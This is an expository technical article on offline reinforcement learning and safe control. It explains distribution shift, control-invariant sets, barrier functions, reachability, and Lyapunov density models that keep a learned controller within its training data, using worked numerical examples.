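# Lyapunov density models and reachability guarantees for staying within offline data

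## Staying near the data as a control problem

Offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, without any new trials. It is useful where trial and error would be too harmful or expensive. A hospital cannot let a half-trained program learn by treating patients, but it may have years of records of what physicians did and how the patients fared. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this example along with others from dialogue systems and robotics. The records provide evidence only about the situations they cover, and outside those a learned controller extrapolates. Because each action starts from the situation the last one produced, a small early departure can eventually take the controller far from anything in the data. A body of work that draws heavily on control theory tries to guarantee that the controller stays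 near the data, however long it runs.

The basic setting is a deterministic system that moves in discrete steps. A state s describes the system at one moment (for a car, its position and speed), an action a is what the controller does, and the dynamics f determine the next state, s' = f(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The dataset consists of transitions (s, a, s'), often with a reward that scores the step. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, human or machine. A learner can use the transitions to fit a policy, an estimate of long-run reward, or a model of f for planning.

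### Distribution shift and model exploitation

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur when the controller runs. Some shift is inevitable, because a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. The 2020 tutorial traces the shift to two causes. The new policy visits different states from the behaviour policy, and maximising expected return pushes the learner towards inputs for which its estimates are too high.

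The tutorial takes a bound from research on imitation that shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the learner is even told the best action at every recorded state, and its policy errs with probability ε on states drawn from the data. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner could also collect the states its own policy visits and learn the best actions there, the bound would be C + Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the two error terms are 10 and 0.1. The extra factor of H arises because the policy may leave the familiar region at any step, and the error rate ε no longer applies outside it, so the policy may keep erring until the run ends. This is a worst case, and a system that drifted back to familiar states on its own would make far fewer mistakes. The harm from a departure therefore depends on whether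 the dynamics allow the system to get back, which cannot be determined from a count of familiar states.

Planning with a learned model adds a difficulty of its own. The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and such a search tends to end where the prediction errs on the high side. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the idea precise. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π when the dynamics are T. Two transition models T and T', say reality and a learned approximation, are exploitable if there are policies π and π' with

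J_T(π) > J_T(π') and J_T'(π') > J_T'(π),

so that ranking the two policies by the learned model reverses their true order. For finite sets of states and actions the paper proves that, once policies may vary their choices with time, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. Good average prediction therefore does not rule out a reversal somewhere. The reversal may of course concern two policies of nearly equal worth, and for a relaxed definition with a tolerance the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

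The problem is more common in some settings than in others. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, using three random seeds and ten test episodes per seed, and finds only small differences. The paper tentatively attributes this to the planner looking a short way ahead and replanning at every step. It adds that its models of other environments may be less accurate. For offline learning, *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) identifies the danger as rollouts (the sequences of states that a model predicts) drifting away from what the data support.

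### Density, support and the in-distribution set

To say how near a controller is to the data one needs a measure. Let P(s, a) be the probability of the pair (s, a) under the distribution that generated the dataset or, where states and actions are continuous, its probability density. The negative logarithm

E(s, a) = −log P(s, a)

then works as a score of unfamiliarity. With natural logarithms a probability of 0.1 scores 2.3, a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9, and a pair that never occurs scores infinity. Nobody has P itself, so in practice a learner fits a density model to the recorded pairs and uses its output in place of E.

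The in-distribution set at level c contains every pair whose probability or density is at least c:

D_c = {(s, a) : P(s, a) ≥ c}, or equivalently E(s, a) ≤ −log c.

The support contains every pair with P(s, a) > 0. Lowering c enlarges D_c until it fills the support as c approaches zero, but at any useful level the two can be very different. A Gaussian's support is the whole space, so requiring pairs to stay in the support excludes nothing, while D_c is a bounded region around the mean. In a finite table of recorded pairs, D_c equals the support once c falls to the smallest positive probability. For continuous data, c also depends on the units (measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100), so a value of c means little outside its own dataset.

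Papers on offline reinforcement learning define support constraints differently. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) applies the strict sense to actions, so the learned policy may not take an action in a state where the behaviour policy never takes it. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an action as supported only if the behaviour policy's probability of taking it exceeds a threshold ε, which is closer to D_c. Both rules use the probability of the action given the state, whereas D_c uses the probability of the state-action pair. If a state appears only once in 10,000 records, the action recorded with it has probability 1 given the state, so either rule accepts it, but the pair has probability 0.0001, so D_c at level 0.001 excludes it. Another family of methods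 restricts the policy to recorded states that a single action can reach.

Being in-distribution does not ensure that a learned model is accurate. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *Lyapunov Density Models*, but adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used.

### Why a check on the next step fails

The obvious way to keep a controller near the data is to reject any action with E(s, a) > −log c. A planner can apply the same test to each step of its plan. This rule is a density constraint, and it checks only the steps within the planning horizon, not what follows them.

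A one-dimensional system shows what goes wrong. Let s' = 2s + a, where the action a is between −1 and 1, and let the data be uniform over states between −2 and 2 and over all actions. The density is 1/8 inside that rectangle and zero outside it, so D_c at c = 0.1 is the whole rectangle. At s = 1.5 every action is familiar, but none can stop the system from eventually leaving the data. The best action, a = −1, leads to s = 2, which is still familiar. From there the best action leads to s = 3, which is outside the data, and each later state is further out.

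Looking further ahead helps, up to a point. Under a = −1 the distance of the state above 1 doubles with every step, since s' − 1 = 2(s − 1). From s = 1.001 the best actions keep the system within the data for nine steps but not for a tenth, so a planner that checks only nine steps accepts a state from which the system is certain to leave the data. Each added step of look-ahead halves the band of states that the planner wrongly accepts, and a horizon of 20 would make the error negligible in this system, but longer horizons do not solve the problem in general. For every planning horizon H, Kang and colleagues construct a data distribution on the integers, with dynamics s' = s + a, for which a reward-seeking planner under a density constraint reaches a state where the probability of every available action can be made arbitrarily low. The planner in their example has the exact dynamics and distribution,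 so the failure comes from the constraint and not from learning error.

Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls such states "irrecoverable". Her example is a drone that flies straight because no obstacle lies within its next step, and then can't turn in time to avoid a tree. A drone that considers the whole flight turns early enough to avoid it.

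The controller needs a control-invariant set, meaning a set in which, from every point, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. In discrete time, a set is control-invariant if every state s in it has an action a such that f(s, a) is also in the set. This condition is sufficient because the controller can apply it again at each new state, and necessary because every action leaves the set immediately from a state where it fails. For s' = 2s + a, the interval from −1 to 1 is control-invariant because the action a = −s leaves the state unchanged. The interval from −2 to 2 is not, although the data cover all of it evenly. To stay in D_c forever, a controller must therefore stay within a control-invariant subset of D_c, which may be much smaller than D_c.

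### A car in front of a wall

The same gap between acceptable now and acceptable for good is familiar from driving. A car is at distance d from a wall and approaches it at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b. Under full braking it travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

v² ≤ 2bd.

With 10 m to go and braking of 5 m/s² the right-hand side is 100, and the highest safe speed is 10 m/s.

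| Speed at 10 m from the wall | Distance needed to stop | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | stops 3.6 m short |
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | stops at the wall |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | hits the wall at 6.6 m/s |

The only constraint on the car is that it must not be in the wall, d ≥ 0. The car satisfies this constraint when it is 10 m away and moving at 12 m/s. It still does after a second of hard braking, when it is half a metre away and moving at 7 m/s. But the collision was already unavoidable at 10 m, so a state can satisfy the constraint without belonging to any control-invariant set that satisfies it.

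The states with v² ≤ 2bd do form such a set. The safe states are those where h = 2bd − v² is at least 0. Under full braking, the distance falls at rate v and the speed at rate b, so h changes at the rate −2bv + 2vb = 0. A car on the boundary, at 10 m and 10 m/s, therefore stays on the boundary until it stops. Full braking is the only safe action there, while a car well inside the set can take any action for a while. A controller that decides only every tenth of a second has to leave a little more room, because the next state must be safe too. At 10 m, it can let the car coast for one interval at speeds up to about 9.5 m/s, and above that it has to brake at once.

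In more complex systems, the safe set has no such formula. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute it numerically for a small car on a race track. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. It can change its speed by at most 1 m/s² and must travel at 0.1 m/s or faster, so it cannot stay safe by stopping. Their plots of the safe positions at different speeds show that the region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises. Braking from the top speed of 1.5 m/s to the minimum takes about 1.1 m, in a workspace of 6 m by 4 m.

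Staying near a dataset has the same structure, with the region where data are sparse replacing the wall. But nobody has written down the equivalent of v² ≤ 2bd for this problem.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability

Checking directly that a set is control-invariant would mean reasoning about every possible future trajectory. Control theory avoids this with certificates, and three kinds are relevant here. A certificate is a function on states together with a condition that one can check state by state.

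The oldest idea concerns stability. An equilibrium is a state s_e at which some action holds the system still, f(s_e, a_e) = s_e. A control Lyapunov function, in the discrete-time form that Kang and colleagues use, is a continuous function W of the state that grows without bound as the state goes to infinity and meets these conditions:

- W(s_e) = 0;
- W(s) > 0 at every other state;
- at every state s there is an action a with W(f(s, a)) ≤ W(s).

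One can think of W as an energy that the controller is always able to keep from rising. A sub-level set of W, the set of all states where W is at or below a chosen value c, is then control-invariant, and the proof takes two lines:

If W(s₀) ≤ c, some action a₀ leads to a state s₁ with W(s₁) ≤ W(s₀) ≤ c. The same argument applies at s₁ and every later state, so W never exceeds c.

Since W is zero only at the equilibrium, small values of c give small invariant sets around it, and the function certifies that a controller can hold the system arbitrarily close to the equilibrium if it starts close enough. This does not guarantee that the system reaches the equilibrium. For that, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) requires W to decrease at a definite rate wherever it is positive. Limits on the action can restrict where the certificate is valid. For s' = 2s + a, the function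 W(s) = |s| meets all the conditions if the action is unlimited. With actions between −1 and 1, no action keeps |s| from growing once |s| exceeds 1, so the certificate is valid only where |s| ≤ 1.

A control Lyapunov function makes every one of its sub-level sets invariant, nested one inside another. Ames and colleagues regard that as excessive when the aim is safety alone. A driver who wants to miss the wall has no need to keep every smaller region around some resting point invariant as well. Their remedy is the control barrier function, a differentiable function h for which h(s) ≥ 0 marks the safe set. In continuous time it must be possible, at every state, to choose an action under which

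dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as the boundary comes nearer, and at the boundary itself it may not fall at all. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition that a system must satisfy on the boundary of an invariant set; the modern version extends the condition to the interior, where a controller can act on it in good time.

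For the braking car h = 2bd − v² is a barrier function on the safe set. If u is the acceleration, with braking negative, then dh/dt = −2v(b + u), and with α(h) = h the rule becomes

u ≤ h/(2v) − b.

At 10 m from the wall and 6 m/s, h is 64 and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.33 m/s². At the same distance and 9 m/s, h is 19 and the rule requires braking of at least 3.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, it requires the full 5 m/s². Ames and colleagues note that if the inequality can also be satisfied outside the safe set, it drives the system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. This does not work for the car, because outside its safe set h is negative and the rule requires more braking than the brakes can deliver.

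Finding a barrier function is the hard part, since no general recipe exists, and a valid one may not certify every state that can be kept safe. For example, h = bd − v² is also valid for the car, but it allows only 7.1 m/s at 10 m.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability removes that slack by computing the largest safe set. It starts from a margin l(s), positive where the constraint holds and negative where it fails, such as the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the worst margin that the system will ever meet if the controller does its best from there on:

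V(s₀) = max over action sequences of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t) ].

In discrete time V satisfies a recursion, V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }. This resembles the equation for long-run reward in reinforcement learning, except that it takes a minimum over time instead of a sum, so a long stretch of safe driving cannot make up for one collision. For the car, V = d − v²/(2b), which gives 3.6 m, 0 and −4.4 m for the three speeds in the table. The negative value means that the car would have needed 4.4 m more room. A state has V ≥ 0 exactly when some sequence of actions from it avoids failure forever. Some papers reverse the signs. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another tutorial, the function is the largest constraint violation along the trajectory, so lower is better.

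Reachability analysis can also allow for disturbances by treating them as an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One is controlled and the other is the opponent, and the analysis finds the positions from which the opponent can cause a loss of separation despite the controller's best response. The opponent sees each of the controller's moves as it happens, so the resulting guarantee holds in the worst case. The analysis can require a lot of computation, because standard methods solve for V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points, and a car with five state variables needs ten billion.

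A control Lyapunov function thus certifies that the system can stay near an equilibrium, and a barrier function certifies that it can stay in one chosen set. The Hamilton–Jacobi value shows, for every state, whether any controller could keep the system safe. Kang and colleagues propose the Lyapunov density model, a function of state and action whose sub-level sets are control-invariant and lie inside the in-distribution sets. Its nested invariant sets make it most similar to a control Lyapunov function. Ames and colleagues consider it excessive to make every sub-level set invariant, but this is useful here because one function then covers every density level c.

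The classical versions of all these methods assume known dynamics. The grid computation evaluates f at each point, and the barrier condition contains f explicitly. Kang and colleagues add that the constraints also usually come from a designer who knows the system's physical limits. A controller that has only a dataset has neither, so it must infer both the boundary of the permitted region and the effects of its actions from the data. Wang and colleagues recommend reachability methods based on reinforcement learning when the system is available only as a black box, but a black box still lets the controller try an action and observe the result, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

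### Planning a few steps at a time

Many of the controllers that these guarantees are meant for use model predictive control (MPC). At each step the controller takes a model f̂ of the dynamics and looks for the sequence of H actions that maximises predicted reward,

r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H), with s_{t+1} = f̂(s_t, a_t),

subject to whatever constraints apply. It executes the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects some of the model's errors as they occur. The horizon is short, typically 10 or 20 steps in the learned systems that Kang and colleagues survey, about 150 times shorter than the task itself. A longer one costs more computation and lets the errors of the model accumulate.

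The choice of constraint matters so much because the horizon is short. If a planner looks one second ahead and is required only to keep the car clear of the wall during that second, then at 10 m from the wall and 12 m/s it finds an acceptable plan, which is to brake hard. Replanning does not help, because by the time the wall comes within the horizon, no acceptable plan is left. A density constraint has the same defect, with unfamiliar states in place of the wall.

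One remedy, described by Wang and colleagues, is to certify safety by finding a feasible plan while the system runs, instead of computing a function beforehand. In one such method, the backup barrier function, the controller simulates a known fallback policy from the current state and checks that it leads to a set already known to be invariant. For the car, the fallback is full braking and the invariant set is standing still short of the wall. The simulation has to run until the car stops, which takes two seconds from 10 m/s. The alternative is to do the long-range reasoning in advance and build it into the planner's constraint. If the next state must satisfy v² ≤ 2bd, a planner that starts in the safe set and looks only one step ahead keeps the car from hitting the wall.

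## The Lyapunov density model and its exact guarantee

The in-distribution set D_c contains state-action pairs, so Kang and colleagues define invariance for pairs. A set of pairs is state-action control-invariant if, from every pair (s₀, a₀) in it, some sequence of later actions a₁, a₂, … keeps all the pairs (s_t, a_t) in the set. They then look for a single function that yields such a set for every density level c.

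### Definition and theorem

Let f be the dynamics and P the density of the data. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function G of state and action that satisfies two conditions at every pair (s, a):

- Non-increase: at the next state there is an action a' with G(f(s, a), a') ≤ G(s, a).
- Density: G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

The non-increase condition comes from control Lyapunov functions and means the controller can always keep G from rising. The density condition ties G to the data by allowing G to be low only where the density is high. The definition assumes that P is positive everywhere, but it can be extended to data with gaps by setting G to infinity wherever P is zero.

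Write G_c for the sub-level set of pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c. The theorem states that G_c is state-action control-invariant and that P(s, a) ≥ c at every pair in it. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any pair (s₀, a₀) in G_c, so that G(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c.
2. The system moves to s₁ = f(s₀, a₀). By the non-increase condition there is an action a₁ with G(s₁, a₁) ≤ G(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c, so (s₁, a₁) is in G_c as well.
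3. The same argument applied to (s₁, a₁) gives a₂, and by induction there is an endless sequence of actions that keeps every pair in G_c.
4. By the density condition, −log P(s_t, a_t) ≤ G(s_t, a_t) ≤ −log c at each step, and therefore P(s_t, a_t) ≥ c.

The proof does not require G to be continuous. For the system s' = 2s + a with uniform data, the best G jumps from log 8 to infinity at the edge of the invariant set, but its sub-level sets are still invariant.

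The theorem guarantees that suitable actions exist, but a controller still has to choose them. It can do so by checking that G(s, a) ≤ −log c before taking action a. If an action passes, at least one action will pass at the next state, so the controller only needs to check the current step.

Two special cases explain the name. If the system never moves, so that f(s, a) = s, then −log P is itself an LDM, because the controller can repeat its action. If G grows without bound and has its only minimum at an equilibrium s_e with action a_e, then W(s) = min over a of G(s, a) − G(s_e, a_e) is a control Lyapunov function.

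### The maximal LDM

Some functions meet both conditions and are useless. If −log P never exceeds some number M, the constant function G = M is an LDM, but its sub-level sets are empty for every c above e^(−M). A controller has the most freedom under the LDM with the largest invariant sets, which Kang and colleagues call the maximal LDM. It has an explicit formula:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ].

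Each possible future has a state-action pair where the data density is lowest. The formula selects the future in which this lowest density is as high as possible, so e^(−G) is the highest density that the system can stay at or above, starting with action a₀ in state s₀.

Each set G_c is as large as possible because it contains every invariant subset of D_c. From any pair in such a subset, some future has −log P ≤ −log c at every step. G is therefore at most −log c at that pair, so the pair belongs to G_c.

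G is a Hamilton–Jacobi value with the sign reversed. If the margin is log P(s, a) − log c, the reachability value of a state-action pair is V = −log c − G(s, a). Changing c only shifts V by a constant, so the same G works for every density level.

### The backup on three states

The formula ranges over endless futures, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Kang and colleagues compute G by repeating an update, the LDM backup. It starts from G₀ = E = −log P and sets

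G_{k+1}(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), min over a' of G_k(f(s, a), a') }.

The new value of an action is the worse of its own unfamiliarity and the best value available at the next state.

An example system has three states and five recorded actions. At s0, "left" leads to s1 and "right" leads to s2. The only action at s1 is "stay". At s2, the controller can "stay" or go "back" to s0.

| State and action | P | E = −log P | After one backup | After two backups |
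|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, left | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| s0, right | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| s1, stay | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| s2, stay | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| s2, back | 0.24 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

At c = 0.1 the threshold is −log 0.1 = 2.30. A density constraint on the next action allows both actions at s0, and it even ranks left as the more familiar. But left ends in s1, where the system must remain at probability 0.01. The first backup detects this:

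- left: max{1.20, 4.61} = 4.61, above the threshold;
- right: max{1.61, min(1.39, 1.43)} = 1.61, below the threshold.

So the LDM allows only right.

The second backup changes one entry, the value of going back from s2. The first backup kept it at 1.43 because it used the old value of 1.20 for left, the most familiar action at s0. That same backup raised left to 4.61, so the best action at s0 is now right, and the value of back becomes max{1.43, min(4.61, 1.61)} = 1.61. A third backup changes nothing.

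The same table applies to other levels. At c = 0.22, the threshold is 1.51, and only staying at s2 passes. At c = 0.005, the threshold is 5.30, and every action passes, including left, because the system can stay at s1 forever, where staying has probability 0.01.

### Why the values converge from below

After k backups, G_k(s, a) is the lowest achievable maximum of E over the current step and the next k steps. This holds because later actions cannot change E(s, a), so taking that term out of the minimisation leaves the same problem one step shorter. Extending the window by a step can raise the maximum but never lower it, so G₀ ≤ G₁ ≤ G₂ ≤ …. No G_k exceeds G, the lowest achievable maximum over the whole future, so the values converge wherever G is finite. Kang describes the process as raising the value of irrecoverable states until they are recoverable with respect to the new value.

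Because the values converge from below, some are too low until the updates finish, and the constraint accepts actions it should reject. After one backup in the example, the action back has the value 1.43 and passes at c = 0.22, although the system must then drop to a density of 0.20 or lower. The constraint rejects back only after the second backup.

Control theorists face the same problem when they compute invariant sets. They usually start from the whole permitted region and repeatedly remove the states from which no action leads back into what is left. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, point out that the intermediate sets are generally not invariant and that the procedure may never finish. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) uses a similar descending iteration for systems that have uncertainty but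 no control input. If one instead starts from a small invariant set and enlarges it, every intermediate set is safe to use.

For an LDM, that would mean starting from a function that already satisfies both conditions. Each backup then yields another valid LDM, with values no higher than before. The starting function must also have non-empty sub-level sets at the levels of interest. The constant function G = M does not, and a backup leaves it unchanged because max{E, M} = M. The undiscounted backup thus has many fixed points, and the maximal LDM is the smallest of them, so the convergence theorem specifies the start G₀ = E.

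The theorem's proof has a gap. Kang and colleagues show that the values rise to a limit, then take that limit to be the maximal LDM by definition. The two can differ because the limit depends on futures of every finite length, while the maximal LDM depends on a single endless future. For example, suppose that at some state the controller can choose any action a with 0 < a ≤ 1, which puts the system at position a. The position then doubles at every step, and the data are sparse beyond 1. For any number of steps, a small enough a keeps the system within the data that long, so the backups never raise the value of actions leading to this state. Yet every choice of a eventually takes the system beyond 1, so no endless future from this state stays within the data.

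*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) gives examples of this failure for invariant sets and shows that it cannot happen if the sets of pairs in the iteration are compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded. In the doubling example, the range of actions is not closed because it excludes a = 0. If it included a = 0, the system could stay at position 0 forever.

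For an LDM, the condition holds if f is continuous and D_c is closed and bounded. It always holds for a finite table, and Bertsekas shows that the sets then stop changing after finitely many steps. The gap therefore matters little in practice, though the theorem needs the extra condition.

### A planner that fails with perfect knowledge

The integer example of Kang and colleagues shows how a density constraint and an LDM differ when the planner knows everything exactly. The system is s' = s + a, with a reward equal to a and a start at 0. For a horizon of two steps, the dataset has these probabilities:

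| State | Recorded actions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/6 |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | +1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0, 1, …, 99 | 1/600 |

State 2 can have any number of actions, and each action becomes rarer as that number grows. The data could come from a player who walks left or right and, after two steps to the right, tries one random action before the recording stops.

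At c = 1/6, the highest level at which the planner has any acceptable plan, two plans from state 0 pass the density constraint: two steps right, for a reward of 2, and two steps left, for a reward of −2. The planner chooses to go right and takes the first step. When it plans again at state 1, one step too late to avoid the problem, it finds no acceptable plan, because the only recorded action there leads to state 2, where every action has probability 1/600.

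The maximal LDM is log 600 = 6.40 for stepping right from 0 and log 6 = 1.79 for stepping left. With the threshold at log 6, only the left step passes. The system then moves to −2 and stays there, at probability 1/6 throughout. It collects a reward of −2, whereas the other planner would have expected a gain.

A planner with a three-step horizon would avoid this trap because its predictions would include state 2 before it committed to a path. Kang and colleagues therefore place the trap further away for longer horizons.

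For any single dataset with tabular probabilities, however, some horizon is long enough. At most 1/c pairs can have probability c or more, so a plan of more than 1/c steps that stays in D_c must repeat a pair, and the controller can then follow that loop forever. In the example, D_c has five pairs, so six steps are always enough. At c = 0.001 the bound is about a thousand steps, far more than learned planners usually look ahead.

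### The spiral system and the source of the data

How much of D_c remains in the invariant set depends on how the data was generated. Kang and colleagues illustrate this by comparing datasets that cover a linear system in different ways. The system has two state variables and one action. Without control, the state spirals outwards from the origin, but a suitable controller can hold it there.

In one dataset, the states are spread evenly over a bounded region and the actions are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, so large actions are rare. Because the system is unstable, small actions can hold it only near the origin, and the invariant set for a high density level is tiny. In another dataset, the actions are scattered around those of a stabilising controller. The common actions therefore stabilise the system, and the invariant set retains most of the volume of the original high-density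 region.

The one-dimensional system s' = 2s + a, with no limit on the action, illustrates the mechanism. Let the states be uniform between −2 and 2, and let the level be c = 0.1. Suppose first that the actions are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so that D_c contains only actions with |a| ≤ 0.59. Holding the state at s requires a = −s, so the system can stay in D_c only where |s| ≤ 0.59, which is 29% of the recorded range.

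Now let the actions be Gaussian around −2s with the same spread. D_c then contains the pairs with |a + 2s| ≤ 0.59. Since a + 2s is the next state, every pair in D_c leads to within 0.59 of the origin, so all of D_c is invariant. The two datasets have the same amount of noise and cover the same states equally well, so counting visited states would not distinguish them.

A third dataset for the spiral system forms a ring around the origin. The LDM shows that, at a suitable density level, the system can circle within the ring indefinitely. Kang and colleagues simulate the policy that always picks the action with the lowest G. A trajectory that starts inside the invariant set stays there, while one that starts in D_c but outside the invariant set leaves D_c, as it must under any policy.

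They computed these LDMs on a grid with 201 points for each state variable and 101 for the action, about four million points in all. This took about a minute on a laptop. For systems too large for a grid, they train a neural network instead.

### Rantzer's density function

Control theory already had something called a Lyapunov density, and it is unrelated to data. Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, considers a system in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x), with an equilibrium at the origin. Suppose there is a non-negative function ρ, smooth away from the origin, such that

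∇·(fρ) > 0 at almost every x,

and such that ρ(x)f(x)/|x| has a finite integral over the region |x| ≥ 1. Then almost every trajectory tends to the origin.

Rantzer interprets ρ as the density of a substance that appears at every point and flows along the trajectories. The inequality means that more of it leaves each small region than enters. In a steady state the substance has to drain somewhere, and it can only drain at the origin, where ρ may be infinite. For dx/dt = −x, the function ρ = x⁻⁴ satisfies the inequality because fρ = −x⁻³ has the positive derivative 3x⁻⁴.

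Convergence from almost every starting point allows exceptions. In a two-variable example of Rantzer's, all trajectories tend to the origin except those that start on a half-line, so no Lyapunov function can exist for the whole plane. In *A converse theorem for density functions*, Rantzer (2002) proves that a density function exists exactly when a system has this almost global stability. *On the almost global stability of invariant sets* extends the approach to discrete time and calls the function both a "Lyapunov density" and "Rantzer's density function".

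An LDM's density P describes where a dataset has records, while ρ describes a flow that the dynamics create. An LDM certifies that the system can remain in a region from every pair in the set, but not that it converges to anything. ρ certifies convergence, with exceptions, and has no level c for a user to choose.

Rantzer's function also has an advantage in controller design because its condition is convex in ρ and uρ together, where u is the control law. The average of two solutions is therefore also a solution. Pairs of control laws and Lyapunov functions lack this property, and for some systems the set of such pairs is disconnected.

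### Density depends on the units

For continuous data, an LDM depends on the choice of coordinates because density does. Switching from metres to centimetres does no harm if the density threshold c is rescaled to match, but a nonlinear change of variable alters which points count as dense.

Suppose a dataset contains speeds v between 0 and 1 m/s, with density 2v. At c = 0.5, the in-distribution set excludes speeds below 0.25 m/s. The same records can be described by v², which is proportional to kinetic energy. Dividing the density by the derivative of v², which is also 2v, gives a density of 1 everywhere, so no density threshold separates slow speeds from fast ones. The support is the same in both descriptions because the conversion factor is positive and finite, so it cannot turn a zero density into a non-zero one.

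Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under weak assumptions, an invertible change of variables can make any distribution uniform, and another can reverse the ranking of points by density. Since the records themselves don't change, they argue that a threshold on density cannot identify unusual points without further assumptions about the representation. The LDM theorem holds in every set of coordinates, but the region it certifies depends on the coordinates when the model uses densities rather than a table of probabilities.

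A region of high density may also contain few records. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰ (roughly 5 × 10²¹) times higher than at that distance, yet practically no samples lie there. A controller that seeks the lowest G could head for such an empty region. Using an LDM to protect a learned model therefore relies on the model's errors being small where density is high in the coordinates the designer chose.

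### What the exact guarantee assumes

The guarantee that a running controller stays in D_c requires the exact density, exact deterministic dynamics, exact minimisation over actions, a start inside the invariant set and a controller that obeys the constraint. The small examples show what happens when each condition fails.

An error in the density at one pair can make an action wrongly pass the threshold. If a density model assigned 0.12 instead of 0.01 to staying at s1, left would have the value max{1.20, 2.12} = 2.12 and pass at c = 0.1. The error would spread to every action that leads to s1. Such an error is also likely, since the pairs that matter most here have the fewest records.

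Errors in the dynamics model also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the model is s' = 2s + a, with actions between −1 and 1 and data between −2 and 2. The invariant states are then those with |s| ≤ 1. If the true system is s' = 2.2s + a, the limit is about 0.83. From s = 0.9, which the LDM wrongly certifies, the best actions lead to 0.98, 1.16, 1.54 and 2.40, so the system leaves the data on the fourth step. The proof also assumes that f(s, a) is a single state, so it does not cover random transitions.

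Inexact minimisation is less dangerous when computing G. If the backup follows a fixed policy at the next state instead of searching for the best action, G converges to the worst unfamiliarity along that policy's path. This G still satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies, but the certified set may be too small. For example, with a policy that goes back from s2 and then left from s0, the value of the action "right" at s0 rises to 4.61, and no action at s0 passes at c = 0.1.

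The search matters more while the controller is running. The theorem guarantees that an acceptable action exists, but a planner that tries a finite number of random actions may miss it. When that happens, Kang and colleagues execute an action from a separate policy trained to minimise G, but the theorem does not guarantee that this action is acceptable.

The system can start inside the set only if the set is not empty. In a finite table, an endless trajectory must revisit some state, so if the recorded transitions contain no loop, G is infinite everywhere and the theorem gives no guarantee. Data from short episodes can easily lack loops, unless the final states count as places where the system may stay.

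If the system starts outside the set, the LDM does not necessarily bring it back. Suppose s1 had a second action, "leave", which returns to s0, and that each action at s1 had probability 0.005. Both actions would then have the value 5.30, because the lowest probability on either path is the current 0.005. A policy that minimises G could therefore choose either action, and may stay at s1 forever.

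The controller must also treat the threshold as a hard limit. If it only subtracts a penalty proportional to G from the reward, a large enough reward for going left will outweigh the penalty. In the original three-state system, going left even once is irreversible because s1 has no way out.

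## The guarantee when the Lyapunov density model is learned from data

A learner with only a dataset has to fit an approximate LDM to the recorded transitions. Kang points out that the LDM can itself suffer from the distribution shift it is meant to prevent. Its values for unfamiliar actions are extrapolations, and the controller relies on those values to decide which actions are too unfamiliar to take.

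### Algorithm 1

Kang and colleagues train a density model, a critic that estimates G, and an actor that proposes the action with the lowest G in each state. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Fit the density model E to the recorded pairs. They use a neural spline flow, an invertible network that turns the data into samples from a simple distribution. The density of any pair then follows from how much the network stretches space there. The density model does not change after this step.
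2. Draw recorded transitions (s, a, s') and compute the target max{E(s, a), γG(s', π(s'))}, where π is the actor. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between G(s, a) and the target.
3. Adjust the actor towards actions with lower G.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The recorded next state s' replaces f(s, a), so this training needs no model of the dynamics. The actor replaces the minimum over a', which is hard to compute when actions are continuous.

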